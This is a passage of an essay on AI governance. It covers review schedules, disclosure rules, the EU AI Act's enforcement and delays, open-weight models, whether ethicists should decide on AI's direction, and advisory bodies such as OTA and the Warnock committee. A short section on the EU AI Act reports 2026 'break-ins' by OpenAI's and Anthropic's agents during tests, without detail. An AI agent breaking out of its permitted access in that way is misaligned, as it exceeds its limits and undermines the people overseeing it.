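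Unlike a triggered review, a scheduled review happens even if nobody has noticed a warning sign. Its main weakness is that it can become a formality. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. AI may also change too much between reviews. Xavier suggests reviewing public bodies' AI controls every three or six months, which would be practical for an agency's internal rules but hardly for legislation.

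#### Compulsory disclosure

We can use the invented example to value evidence. Suppose a disclosure rule would reveal, early enough for the regulator to act, whether AI was dangerous. She would then wait if it was benign, for a loss of 0, and impose strict rules if it was dangerous, for a loss of 10. If the probability of danger is 10%, her expected loss would fall from 4.3 to 1, so the information is worth 3.3. At 1.7% it is worth about 1.5, and at the sceptics' 0.12% about 0.1. Everyone should therefore want some disclosure, but sceptics should want it only if the burden is very small. Real disclosure is worth less than these figures because it won't settle whether AI is dangerous.

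California now requires large developers to publish and justify any significant change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The chief weakness is that companies still decide how to describe what they disclose. Zhu points out that neither set of rules requires a list of every change, so a company could explain why it had revised its framework without mentioning half of the commitments it had weakened. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its main policy. Zhu checked only one of these copies in full, and it showed all five significant changes in that revision.

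### The EU AI Act as a test case

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and phased it in. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

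Parts of the Act were designed to be updated without a new law. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the Commission can change that threshold. It may need to, because developers now also improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, and the threshold counts only the computing power used in training.

The first test of the new powers came within weeks. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response to this year's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’*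 (Constantin, 2026) explains that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. If the exemption applies, the Commission can police the models that companies sell but not the tests in which the break-ins happened, and its power to adjust a threshold would not change that.

#### Planned adaptation or yielding to pressure

Meanwhile the EU postponed another part of the Act, the duties for many high-risk systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

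The official reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to set up their regulators, as the law firm CMS explains. Companies would have had to comply before being told exactly how. The Omnibus also tightened some rules by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, and by expanding the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

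Other evidence suggests the changes were a response to pressure. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Commission's original proposal as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. It also reports that negotiators exempted AI in machinery from having to comply with two laws at once after German Chancellor Friedrich Merz lobbied for the change.

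Planned adaptation would have meant deciding in advance what would justify a delay. The 2024 law let the Commission write substitute specifications if the standards were late, but it didn't provide for postponing the duties. The Commission then proposed an if-then rule, under which the duties would start once the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The postponement is therefore better described as a repair than as planned adaptation, though a reasonable one given the missing standards. The machinery exemption looks more like yielding to pressure, but there is also a case for sparing companies from duplicate rules.

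The EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, where researchers have documented discrimination, but kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, whose worst risks are much more disputed. A policy that followed the strength of the evidence would probably have done the opposite. None of the official reasons for the delay was that the systems had turned out to be safer than expected. Part of the explanation may be that the delayed rules apply to far more companies, so the EU had more preparation to do and more businesses to placate.

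### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the future

People can support the same rule for different reasons, which is known in constitutional law as an *incompletely theorised agreement*. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose such agreements as a way for people worried about AI's present harms to work with people worried about its long-term harms.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, identified policies that both sides supported, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both sides agreed that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret. They also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently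 in early 2029, but this year's mathematical proofs have already shown that forecast to be wrong. Most of the policies still make sense, because audits and whistleblowers are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

The essay grew out of a workshop where some of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. But only a handful of people took part, and the measures they agreed on are fairly cheap and can be reversed by governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos and found much less common ground. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants an international halt or strict controls. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an enemy of progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to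 refuse harmful systems. Manifestos exaggerate disagreement because people write them to rally supporters, but these demands are incompatible.

#### Pauses

Agreement breaks down over pauses because their downsides are large and immediate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal, proposed by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate all existing ones. For someone who expects AI to be a normal technology, the deal would mean slower progress and a great deal of state power, with almost no benefit. In the invented example, a sceptic who puts the danger at 0.12% loses more than 80 times as much from strict rules as they would expect to lose from waiting. A shorter pause wouldn't be much of a compromise, because the sceptic would still see no benefit and the concerned camp might think it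 too short to make AI safe.

The two teams also disagree about which risks deserve attention at all. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can label some risks speculative and give them low priority. Because of this disagreement, a rule for setting priorities can't be neutral between the teams.

#### Open release

The other hard case is whether developers may publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Open release lets researchers study a model and people adapt it to languages and uses that large companies neglect. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile. But users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can recall the copies. If a regulator allows a release and later learns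 that the model is dangerous, tightening the rules can't undo the release, so review dates and triggers are of little use by then.

One proposed compromise is to judge each release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself. Another proposed compromise is to release a model to progressively larger groups, which gives testers time to find problems before the final, irreversible step.

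Open models also limit what rules for closed models can achieve. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If that gap persists, a rule that restricts closed models once they reach a dangerous capability would give governments roughly three months to prepare before anyone could download a model with a similar capability.

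## Whether ethicists know better, and whether that entitles them to decide

AI researchers can estimate how soon a dangerous model might become downloadable. Their training doesn't tell them how large a chance of disaster is worth accepting for the sake of faster medical progress, or how much people alive now should give up for people born in 2200. Ethicists study trade-offs like these for a living, so a regulator might reasonably turn to them. The argument for letting them settle the matter runs as follows:

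1. Some answers to questions about a technology's long-run direction are better than others.
2. Training in ethics makes people likelier to find the better answers.
3. Outsiders can tell who has this skill.
4. Those who know better should decide.
5. Therefore ethicists whom outsiders can recognise as skilled should decide.

### Whether some answers are better than others

For much of the twentieth century, many leading British philosophers denied that their subject could guide anyone. A. J. Ayer argued that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business" of moral philosophers. Singer (2015) recounts in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* how this changed, partly because students during the Vietnam War wanted courses on the issues of the day.

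The first premise doesn't require moral facts of the kind Ayer rejected. Even if moral judgements only express attitudes, an attitude can rest on a factual mistake or clash with the person's other attitudes. If someone wants AI to replace human judges because she thinks software is never biased, her view is poorly founded.

This is enough to make some answers better than others, but it may leave several good ones. Of two people who knew all the facts and had consistent views, one might prefer a future of contented leisure and the other a future of struggle and achievement. If neither is mistaken, an expert can rule out bad answers but can't choose between the good ones.

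### Whether training in ethics helps

Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to think, will reach "a soundly based conclusion" more often than someone who doesn't. Meaning well is not enough when values conflict. If a rich man overpays you by mistake, returning the money would be honest, but giving it to famine relief might be more charitable. To decide what to do, you need relevant facts, a way of combining them with your moral views and some protection against bias. People who enjoy meat, for instance, have a motive to conclude that eating it is harmless.

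A soundly based conclusion may still be wrong. In his later lecture, Singer points out that teachers grade ethics essays on the quality of the argument, not on whether they agree with the conclusion. This shows that people can be more or less skilled at moral reasoning. The second premise also requires that people with this skill are more likely to be right.

Singer's own best-known argument shows the gap between the two. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who fail to give a similar amount to save a child in a poor country. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, and he accepts that giving up either one would remove the conflict. Few people would decide that the child in the pond doesn't matter. In disputes about AI, though, reasonable people may disagree about which belief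 to give up.

There is fairly good evidence that philosophers reason well. *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes a sample of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of simple sums with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. The training may not be the cause, since careful thinkers may be more likely to study philosophy.

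#### Experiments on philosophers' judgement

If ethicists reliably grasp the right answers, irrelevant details shouldn't change their judgements much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by varying the order of paired, familiar dilemmas. In one pair, a runaway boxcar will kill five people. Someone can save them either by switching it to a track where it will kill one person or by pushing a man in front of it. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, 54% of philosophers who read the switch case first rated the two acts equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who read the pushing case first. For those with doctorates in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

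The pair repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other, in random order. The other was the pushing case for half of the participants and, for the rest, a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

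| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the pushing case | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read the trapdoor case | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either case | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either case | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists shifted most, but this comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance. Philosophers as a whole shifted about as much as other academics.

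The researchers also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, and 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect of order or wording, and neither did being familiar with the problem or having a stable opinion about it beforehand.

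People's answers to the second scenario they read moved towards what they would have said under the first wording. This counts against one possible excuse, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. If that were the reason, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario as on the first.

Later work is slightly more favourable to ethicists. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the philosophers showed no significant difference. But the disease wording swayed both groups. Overall,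 the effects were somewhat smaller for philosophers, though the difference could have been due to chance.

These experiments measure quick reactions to very short stories, whereas philosophers usually spend months defending a conclusion against critics. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, thinks intuitive expertise in philosophy is largely a myth, but also that philosophers mostly rely on arguments rather than intuition. One result supports the view that considered principles are steadier. It concerns the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2012, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine, with 62% accepting it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance.

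The experiments therefore give a regulator good reason to distrust an ethicist's immediate reaction, but much less reason to distrust a published argument that the regulator can check. Anyone asking ethicists about AI risk should describe it both as a 95% chance of survival and as a 5% chance of extinction, and see whether the advice changes.

#### Disagreement about theory

Ethicists also disagree about the basis of their subject. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), their article on the results, reports that respondents divided fairly evenly between three theories of right action. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of good results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person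 of good character would do. If only one of these theories is correct, most philosophers have chosen a wrong one. The survey may exaggerate the division, since Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the available answers often overlapped and left out other positions.

People with different moral theories can still agree about particular cases. All three camps condemn a company that hides evidence that its product kills people, and most philosophers in the survey would divert the trolley to save five people. Doctors can also agree on a treatment while disputing why it works.

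Ethical theories diverge most on questions about the very long run. Suppose one policy leads to a billion people with a well-being of 90 each, and another to 20 billion with a well-being of 10. The second has the larger total, at 200 billion against 90 billion, but the first has a far higher average. Philosophers have argued about such choices since Derek Parfit raised them around 1970, and they still have no shared verdict to appeal to.

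#### Whether philosophers only organise what everyone knows

David Archard rejects several of the usual arguments against moral expertise but offers another in "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts" (2011). He argues that modern moral philosophers test their theories against common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. He concludes that philosophers can develop these rules into a fuller system but have no separate source of moral knowledge. Gordon's "Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!" (2014) disputes this conclusion.

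A comparison with grammar helps show how much Archard's argument proves. Linguists rely on ordinary speakers to tell them which sentences sound right, but they have real expertise because they can state rules that most speakers follow without being able to explain. Yet if a linguist's theory implied that nearly everyone spoke their own language wrongly, people would reject the theory. Ethics allows more room for correction than grammar, because whole societies have accepted slavery and later seen that it was wrong.

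Common sense also offers little guidance on some long-run questions. Few people have a settled opinion on whether a million copies of one AI system would count as one person or a million. Ethicists probably have their largest advantage on such questions, since they have at least thought about them, but they also have the least to check their answers against.

### Whether outsiders can tell who is skilled

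Ethicists don't get the kind of feedback that surgeons, forecasters and chess players do, so they can't easily improve by practice, and nobody can rank them by results. A hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients survive, and a tournament can score its forecasters. Chess players learn quickly whether a move was a mistake, and their ratings are an especially good measure of skill. Horvath calculates from these ratings that a typical international master would lose to an average club player only about 0.6% of the time.

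An outsider could test an ethicist's judgment on easy cases, but in practice this means checking whether the ethicist agrees with the outsider. The test would exclude an ethicist who saw nothing wrong with torture, but in a slave-owning society it would also have excluded the people who condemned slavery.

A regulator choosing an adviser could look for indirect signs of skill. A good ethicist can state an opponent's case in terms the opponent accepts, and sometimes reaches conclusions that are inconvenient for her. Rivals respect her work even when they reject it. These signs are better evidence of careful reasoning than of correct conclusions. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) emphasises tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. If much of moral skill is tacit, a nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients may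 have some that a professor lacks, and it won't show in a list of publications.

The philosopher Jakob Lohmar argues that people have strong moral reasons to try to identify moral experts, if there are any. But philosophers disagree about what to do after finding one. Alison Hills thinks that people should usually try to understand why an act is right, which they can't do simply by taking somebody's word for it. David Enoch replies that refusing to defer can put other people at risk for the sake of one's own moral independence. Someone who has supported several wars and regretted each one, and whose friend judged all of them correctly from the start, is more likely to support an unjust war if he trusts his own judgement again instead of his friend's.

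Enoch's argument is strong when applied to officials, whose mistakes mainly affect others. But it supports listening to advisers only if they have a record of past successes, which ethicists seldom have on questions about the far future.

### Why knowing better may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund once explained the appeal of the last premise. If some people know what a society ought to do, he wrote, there is "a strong reason", though perhaps not a conclusive one, for giving them the power to make it happen. He later became the best-known critic of this inference from knowledge to power. In a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference the *expert/boss fallacy*.

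A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but this gives her no right to lock his fridge. That would require a further principle. Estlund thinks that a principle justifying political power must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, and that claims of expertise fail this test. Even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, so we can't expect everyone to accept that knowledge as a reason to obey them. Ethicists are in a weaker position than economists, because the order effects and the three-way split over theory give citizens good grounds for doubt.

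#### Replies from defenders of expert rule

*Epistocracy* means rule by the knowledgeable. John Stuart Mill proposed a mild form of it in 1861, in which everyone would have a vote but educated people would have more than one. In *The Bossy Majority* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan defended expert power against Estlund. He argued that a panel of economists that stops the majority from imposing a tariff mainly prevents the majority from bossing consumers around. He added that if it is arrogant for experts to boss people around, it must be more arrogant for a less informed majority to do so.

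Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too, and that there can be legitimate bosses. He denied only that "because I know best" makes them legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that this was a better reason than "because there are more of us", and suspected Estlund of defining acceptability so that democracy would win. Caplan is right that being outnumbered is a poor reason to obey, but this only shows that majorities, like experts, still need a justification.

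Jason Brennan's reply avoids the fallacy. As Caplan relates in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and compares them to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. The defendant can object to that jury without claiming that anyone in particular has a right to replace it. This argument improves on "I know best", but it gives ethicists little support for a claim to decide. At most it justifies taking power away from people who decide carelessly, and they might include an ethicist who knew nothing about computer security.

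Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that Estlund's objection fails against some forms of expert rule. But he also gives a new reason to doubt that better judgement justifies more power, which is that who decides can affect which options are available. Suppose an expert panel can choose between plans worth 10, 20 and 30, and picks the best. If the public decided instead, people might cooperate more willingly, which would make plans worth 40 and 50 possible. The public could then pick the second-best plan and still do better than the panel. This may well apply to slowing AI, because a slowdown would need years of public support.

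### A panel that is right nine times in ten

Suppose everyone knows that a panel's moral judgements are right nine times in ten. The panel proposes an irreversible step, such as permanently handing the government to a carefully designed AI, and most people reject it. Should the step go ahead?

The probability that this proposal is right depends not only on the panel's 90% record but also on the majority's record and on how often such proposals are right. Suppose the odds were even before anyone gave an opinion, and the majority is right 60% of the time, independently of the panel. (If citizens judged independently of one another, then by the jury theorem a large majority would be much more reliable.) The panel's approval multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the majority's rejection multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. The odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. But if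 only one in ten proposals for drastic, permanent change is right to begin with, the probability is 40%.

Even at 86%, or odds of 6 to 1, someone who cares only about results might refuse to take the step. If it does 100 units of good when right and 1,000 units of lasting harm when wrong, its expected value is 6/7 × 100 − 1/7 × 1,000, or roughly −57. Giving the panel standing power would be riskier still. If it made ten such decisions, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of at least one permanent mistake would be 65%.

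To separate the question of authority from the arithmetic, suppose the harm from a mistake is only 300, so the expected value is about +43. A pure consequentialist would now go ahead, unless forcing the step on people did enough damage to cancel the gain. Estlund's answer is less clear. His objection to experts relies on reasonable people being able to doubt them, and nobody can reasonably doubt this panel's record. He could still say its members might share a hidden bias about this particular question. Someone who thinks everyone is entitled to an equal say would refuse even if the panel had never been wrong.

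Intuitions also change with the subject. Suppose the panel wants to deflect an asteroid and most people refuse because they don't believe it will hit. Many readers will want the panel to act, since the public also wants to survive and is mistaken only about how to do so. If the panel wants to replace human government forever, many will object even if its record improves to 99 in 100, because it is choosing people's purposes for them. Others will find this inconsistent. They will say that if the new government would be better for everyone, including people not yet born, today's majority has no more right to deny it to them than the panel does.

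That last reply is hard to dismiss, but it holds only if we know how accurate the panel is. Real ethicists have no such record of accuracy, so the story can't justify giving them power.

### Technical experts and company leaders

Some of the premises are easier to establish for engineers than for ethicists. Outsiders can often tell who knows how to build a model, because they can see whether it runs. But engineers' expertise is mainly in the technology, and its long-run direction also depends on politics, economics and values. Even their forecasts of capabilities have been far from reliable.

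In May 2023, many prominent AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" in support of plans for global governance. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented a divided field as if it agreed. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous signatory, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and describes himself as "mildly depressed". Hinton's warning may still be right, but his temperament is a poor reason for other people to defer to him.

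According to Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, nearly all data scientists accept that they can't minimise two particular kinds of prediction error at once, but fewer would agree that a model's accuracy matters more than people's ability to understand its decisions. The second claim is about what a court or hospital owes the people it judges or treats, and knowing more statistics won't settle it.

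Some data scientists conclude that, because of their special knowledge, they should act as stewards or *fiduciaries*, people who must protect someone else's interests, as doctors must. Greene and colleagues explain that this role requires loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest. Special knowledge is a good argument for a duty to warn the public, but a weaker one for a power to decide, because people can't opt out of the society that AI produces the way patients can change doctors or refuse treatment.

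The heads of AI companies have a further advantage because they see models that nobody outside has used, but they also have much more to gain. Ben Green argues in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) that the industry's dispute is less about whether ethics is desirable than about who gets to define it, and that companies can call themselves ethical without changing much. A financial interest doesn't show that a company head is wrong, and Amodei's delay went against Anthropic's immediate interest. But such an interest makes it harder for outsiders to tell knowledge from salesmanship, as the third premise requires them to do.

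A company doesn't need superior wisdom to decide not to build something, because it is only restraining itself. But a company that releases a powerful model nobody can recall is choosing a risk for everyone. Estlund's question about what entitles people who know better to decide for others fully applies to the release, however well the company understands the model.

### What ethicists can do without deciding

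Much of what ethicists are good at requires no authority over anyone. When a minister asks whether an AI system is safe enough, ethicists can divide the question into parts she can discuss: how likely the harm is, who would suffer it, whether those people would share the benefits, and whether anyone could reverse the decision. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defends a role of this kind, in which philosophers help people make more informed choices by showing what each view commits them to. People may still reasonably disagree about which commitments to accept.

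Ethicists can also find value judgements in calculations that look technical. Economists often *discount* future harms, counting them for less the later they occur. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth of a death today. At 1%, it counts for more than a third. There may be good reasons to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer, and to discount harms that may never happen. But discounting a life merely because it comes later is a moral choice, and a minister who sees only the final total won't know she has accepted it.

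Another job for ethicists is to speak for people who can't take part, including future generations and unborn settlers in space. Unlike most constituents, these people can never correct or dismiss their representative. Ethicists also disagree about what future people would want. It is safer to ask ethicists to make sure that a decision takes these interests into account than to let them vote on behalf of billions of strangers.

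Ethicists' advice can have large effects even when they have no veto. Singer notes that a bibliography listed 94 works on the moral status of animals from the first 1,970 years of the Christian era and 240 from the next 18. Several leaders of the animal movement say that his book *Animal Liberation* first drew their attention to the issue, and the European Union later banned the most extreme ways of confining calves, pigs and hens. Singer admits that it is hard to say how much the book contributed, but any effect it had came from persuading readers who were free to ignore it.

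Many people ignore ethical advice. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers considered dilemmas from their work. The researchers found no evidence that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, influenced the participants' decisions.

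A power to delay would give advice more weight without letting advisers decide. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, but the elected House of Commons can then pass them anyway. An ethics body could require a company or government to answer its objections in public and wait a few months before taking an irreversible step. The power to delay is still power, especially over companies racing each other, so an elected body would have to grant it and be able to take it away.

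## What ethicists and scientists do on advisory bodies

Most ethicists and scientists who advise on technology have no power to delay it. Their influence depends on who can appoint and remove them, what information they can see, whether anyone must respond to their advice, and whether they can stop anything. It is hard to do well on all four because, for example, a company is most willing to share its secrets with advisers it can dismiss.

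| Body | Who appoints | What members may see | Must anyone answer? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | A board of Congress members, half from each party | Federal agencies' information, and more by subpoena | No | No |
| UK's Warnock committee on embryo research, 1982–1984 | Ministers | Evidence that people chose to submit | No | No, but Parliament made its limit law |
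| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Google | What Google chose to show | No | No |
| Safety and ethics staff at AI companies | The company | Often unreleased models and internal records | Only if company policy says so | Rarely |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers, and the chair leads the writers | Mostly published research | No | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly | Existing research | No | No |
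| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | Research, and company documents if the Commission agrees to request them | The Commission receives its alerts but need not act | No, but an alert can lead to an investigation |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the early 1960s the US Congress had to judge space and weapons programmes with very little scientific advice of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 mainly to get technical advice from outside the president's agencies, according to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995). Lawmakers are in a similar position today when they ask AI companies how dangerous AI is.

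The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how the office (OTA) advised Congress. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies and appointed a director for up to six years. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study. OTA's staff, limited to 143 in its last decade, brought in outside specialists and people with a stake in the subject. Its reports set out Congress's options and their likely effects but didn't recommend one. Many politicians preferred these to the National Academies' reports, which usually recommended a course of action.

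OTA produced about 750 publications. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a Republican congressman's tribute to the agency, says that one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, and that nearly 15,000 people took part in a study of offshore energy. OTA also published a report on tanker safety and oil spills in 1975. It was still relevant enough to reissue in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, though its good advice had not prevented the accident.

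#### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both houses in 1994 promising smaller government, and they began with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, said the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated work other agencies could do, but conceded that it had "done a good job". OTA's budget was $21.3 million a year. A plan to move it into the Congressional Research Service with about a quarter fewer staff and a third less money failed, and OTA closed in September 1995.

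Older complaints had made the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) easier to attack. Some of its reports took 18 months or more and arrived after Congress had decided. Republicans also suspected bias, especially over President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, replied that OTA had said the technology wouldn't work as claimed because its staff could see that it wouldn't.

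Scientists who reach an unwelcome conclusion will look biased to the people whose policy it undermines, whether or not they are. Republicans had better reason to complain about OTA's choice of subjects. Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House for all but OTA's last few months, so they had more say over what it studied. Richard Sclove, a scholar of technology and democracy, argued that OTA's neutral tone hid the value judgements involved in framing a study and deciding which effects mattered.

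OTA had a balanced board and excellent access to information, but it depended each year on funding from Congress, which it advised. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could revive it by funding it again. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to do so (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of OTA's work. A draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) would guarantee GAO's technology office $13.4 million a year for ten years, less than half of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation.

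### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The technique left spare embryos that researchers wanted to study. In July 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* recounts. Warnock knew almost nothing about embryology and, according to the Science Museum, relied heavily on the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, a member of her committee.

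The committee couldn't derive a limit from a shared moral theory. People who believed an embryo has a full right to life from conception would set the limit at zero days, while those who thought an embryo can't be wronged until it can feel something could accept a limit many weeks later.

The Warnock committee recommended a limit of 14 days. Shortly after day 14, a groove called the primitive streak forms and the embryo can no longer split into identical twins, so it will become at most one individual. An embryo at 14 days also can't feel pain. There were arguments for other limits, such as the 17 days that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested because the nervous system starts to develop then. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that the committee never claimed that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

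Warnock proposed a number of days because a law needs certainty, according to an account from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. Two embryologists might disagree about whether a streak had started to form, but an inspector can check a date. A motorway speed limit works the same way. No theory of safety implies exactly 70 miles an hour, but drivers and police need a number, and some numbers would be plainly unreasonable.

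#### How the limit became law

Three of the 16 members of Warnock's committee, which could only make recommendations, opposed all research on embryos. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have effectively banned it, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned for the research, and in 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it up to 14 days. The same law followed the committee's recommendation to set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which can refuse a laboratory a licence.

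Researchers got legal protection, and their opponents got a firm 14-day limit backed by criminal penalties. Neither side had to accept the other's view of embryos, so the compromise is a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement. The limit was also easy to follow, because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. Australia, Canada, Japan, India and other countries adopted the same limit.

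#### The challenge since 2016

In 2016 researchers reported growing embryos for up to 13 days, so the 14-day limit had begun to prevent experiments they could otherwise do. Some scientists now want to extend it to 28 days. According to the law firm Bristows, they argue that the third and fourth weeks are a "black box", and that studying them could help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), part of a review, sets out the arguments without taking a side.

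Critics reply that a limit that moves as soon as scientists reach it was never really a limit. Warnock opposed an extension because she feared that opponents of embryo research would use the debate to attack embryo research as a whole. But the committee had weighed respect for embryos against the benefits of research in 1984, when research on the third and fourth weeks of development was impossible. A possible new benefit is a good reason to weigh them again, though the public may not trust a new limit as it trusted the old one.

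The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act is a similar line, because regulators can measure computing power more easily than danger. But it is likely to become outdated sooner than the 14-day limit on embryo research. Human embryos reach much the same stage by day 14 in any decade, while developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computing power.

### Ethics inside companies

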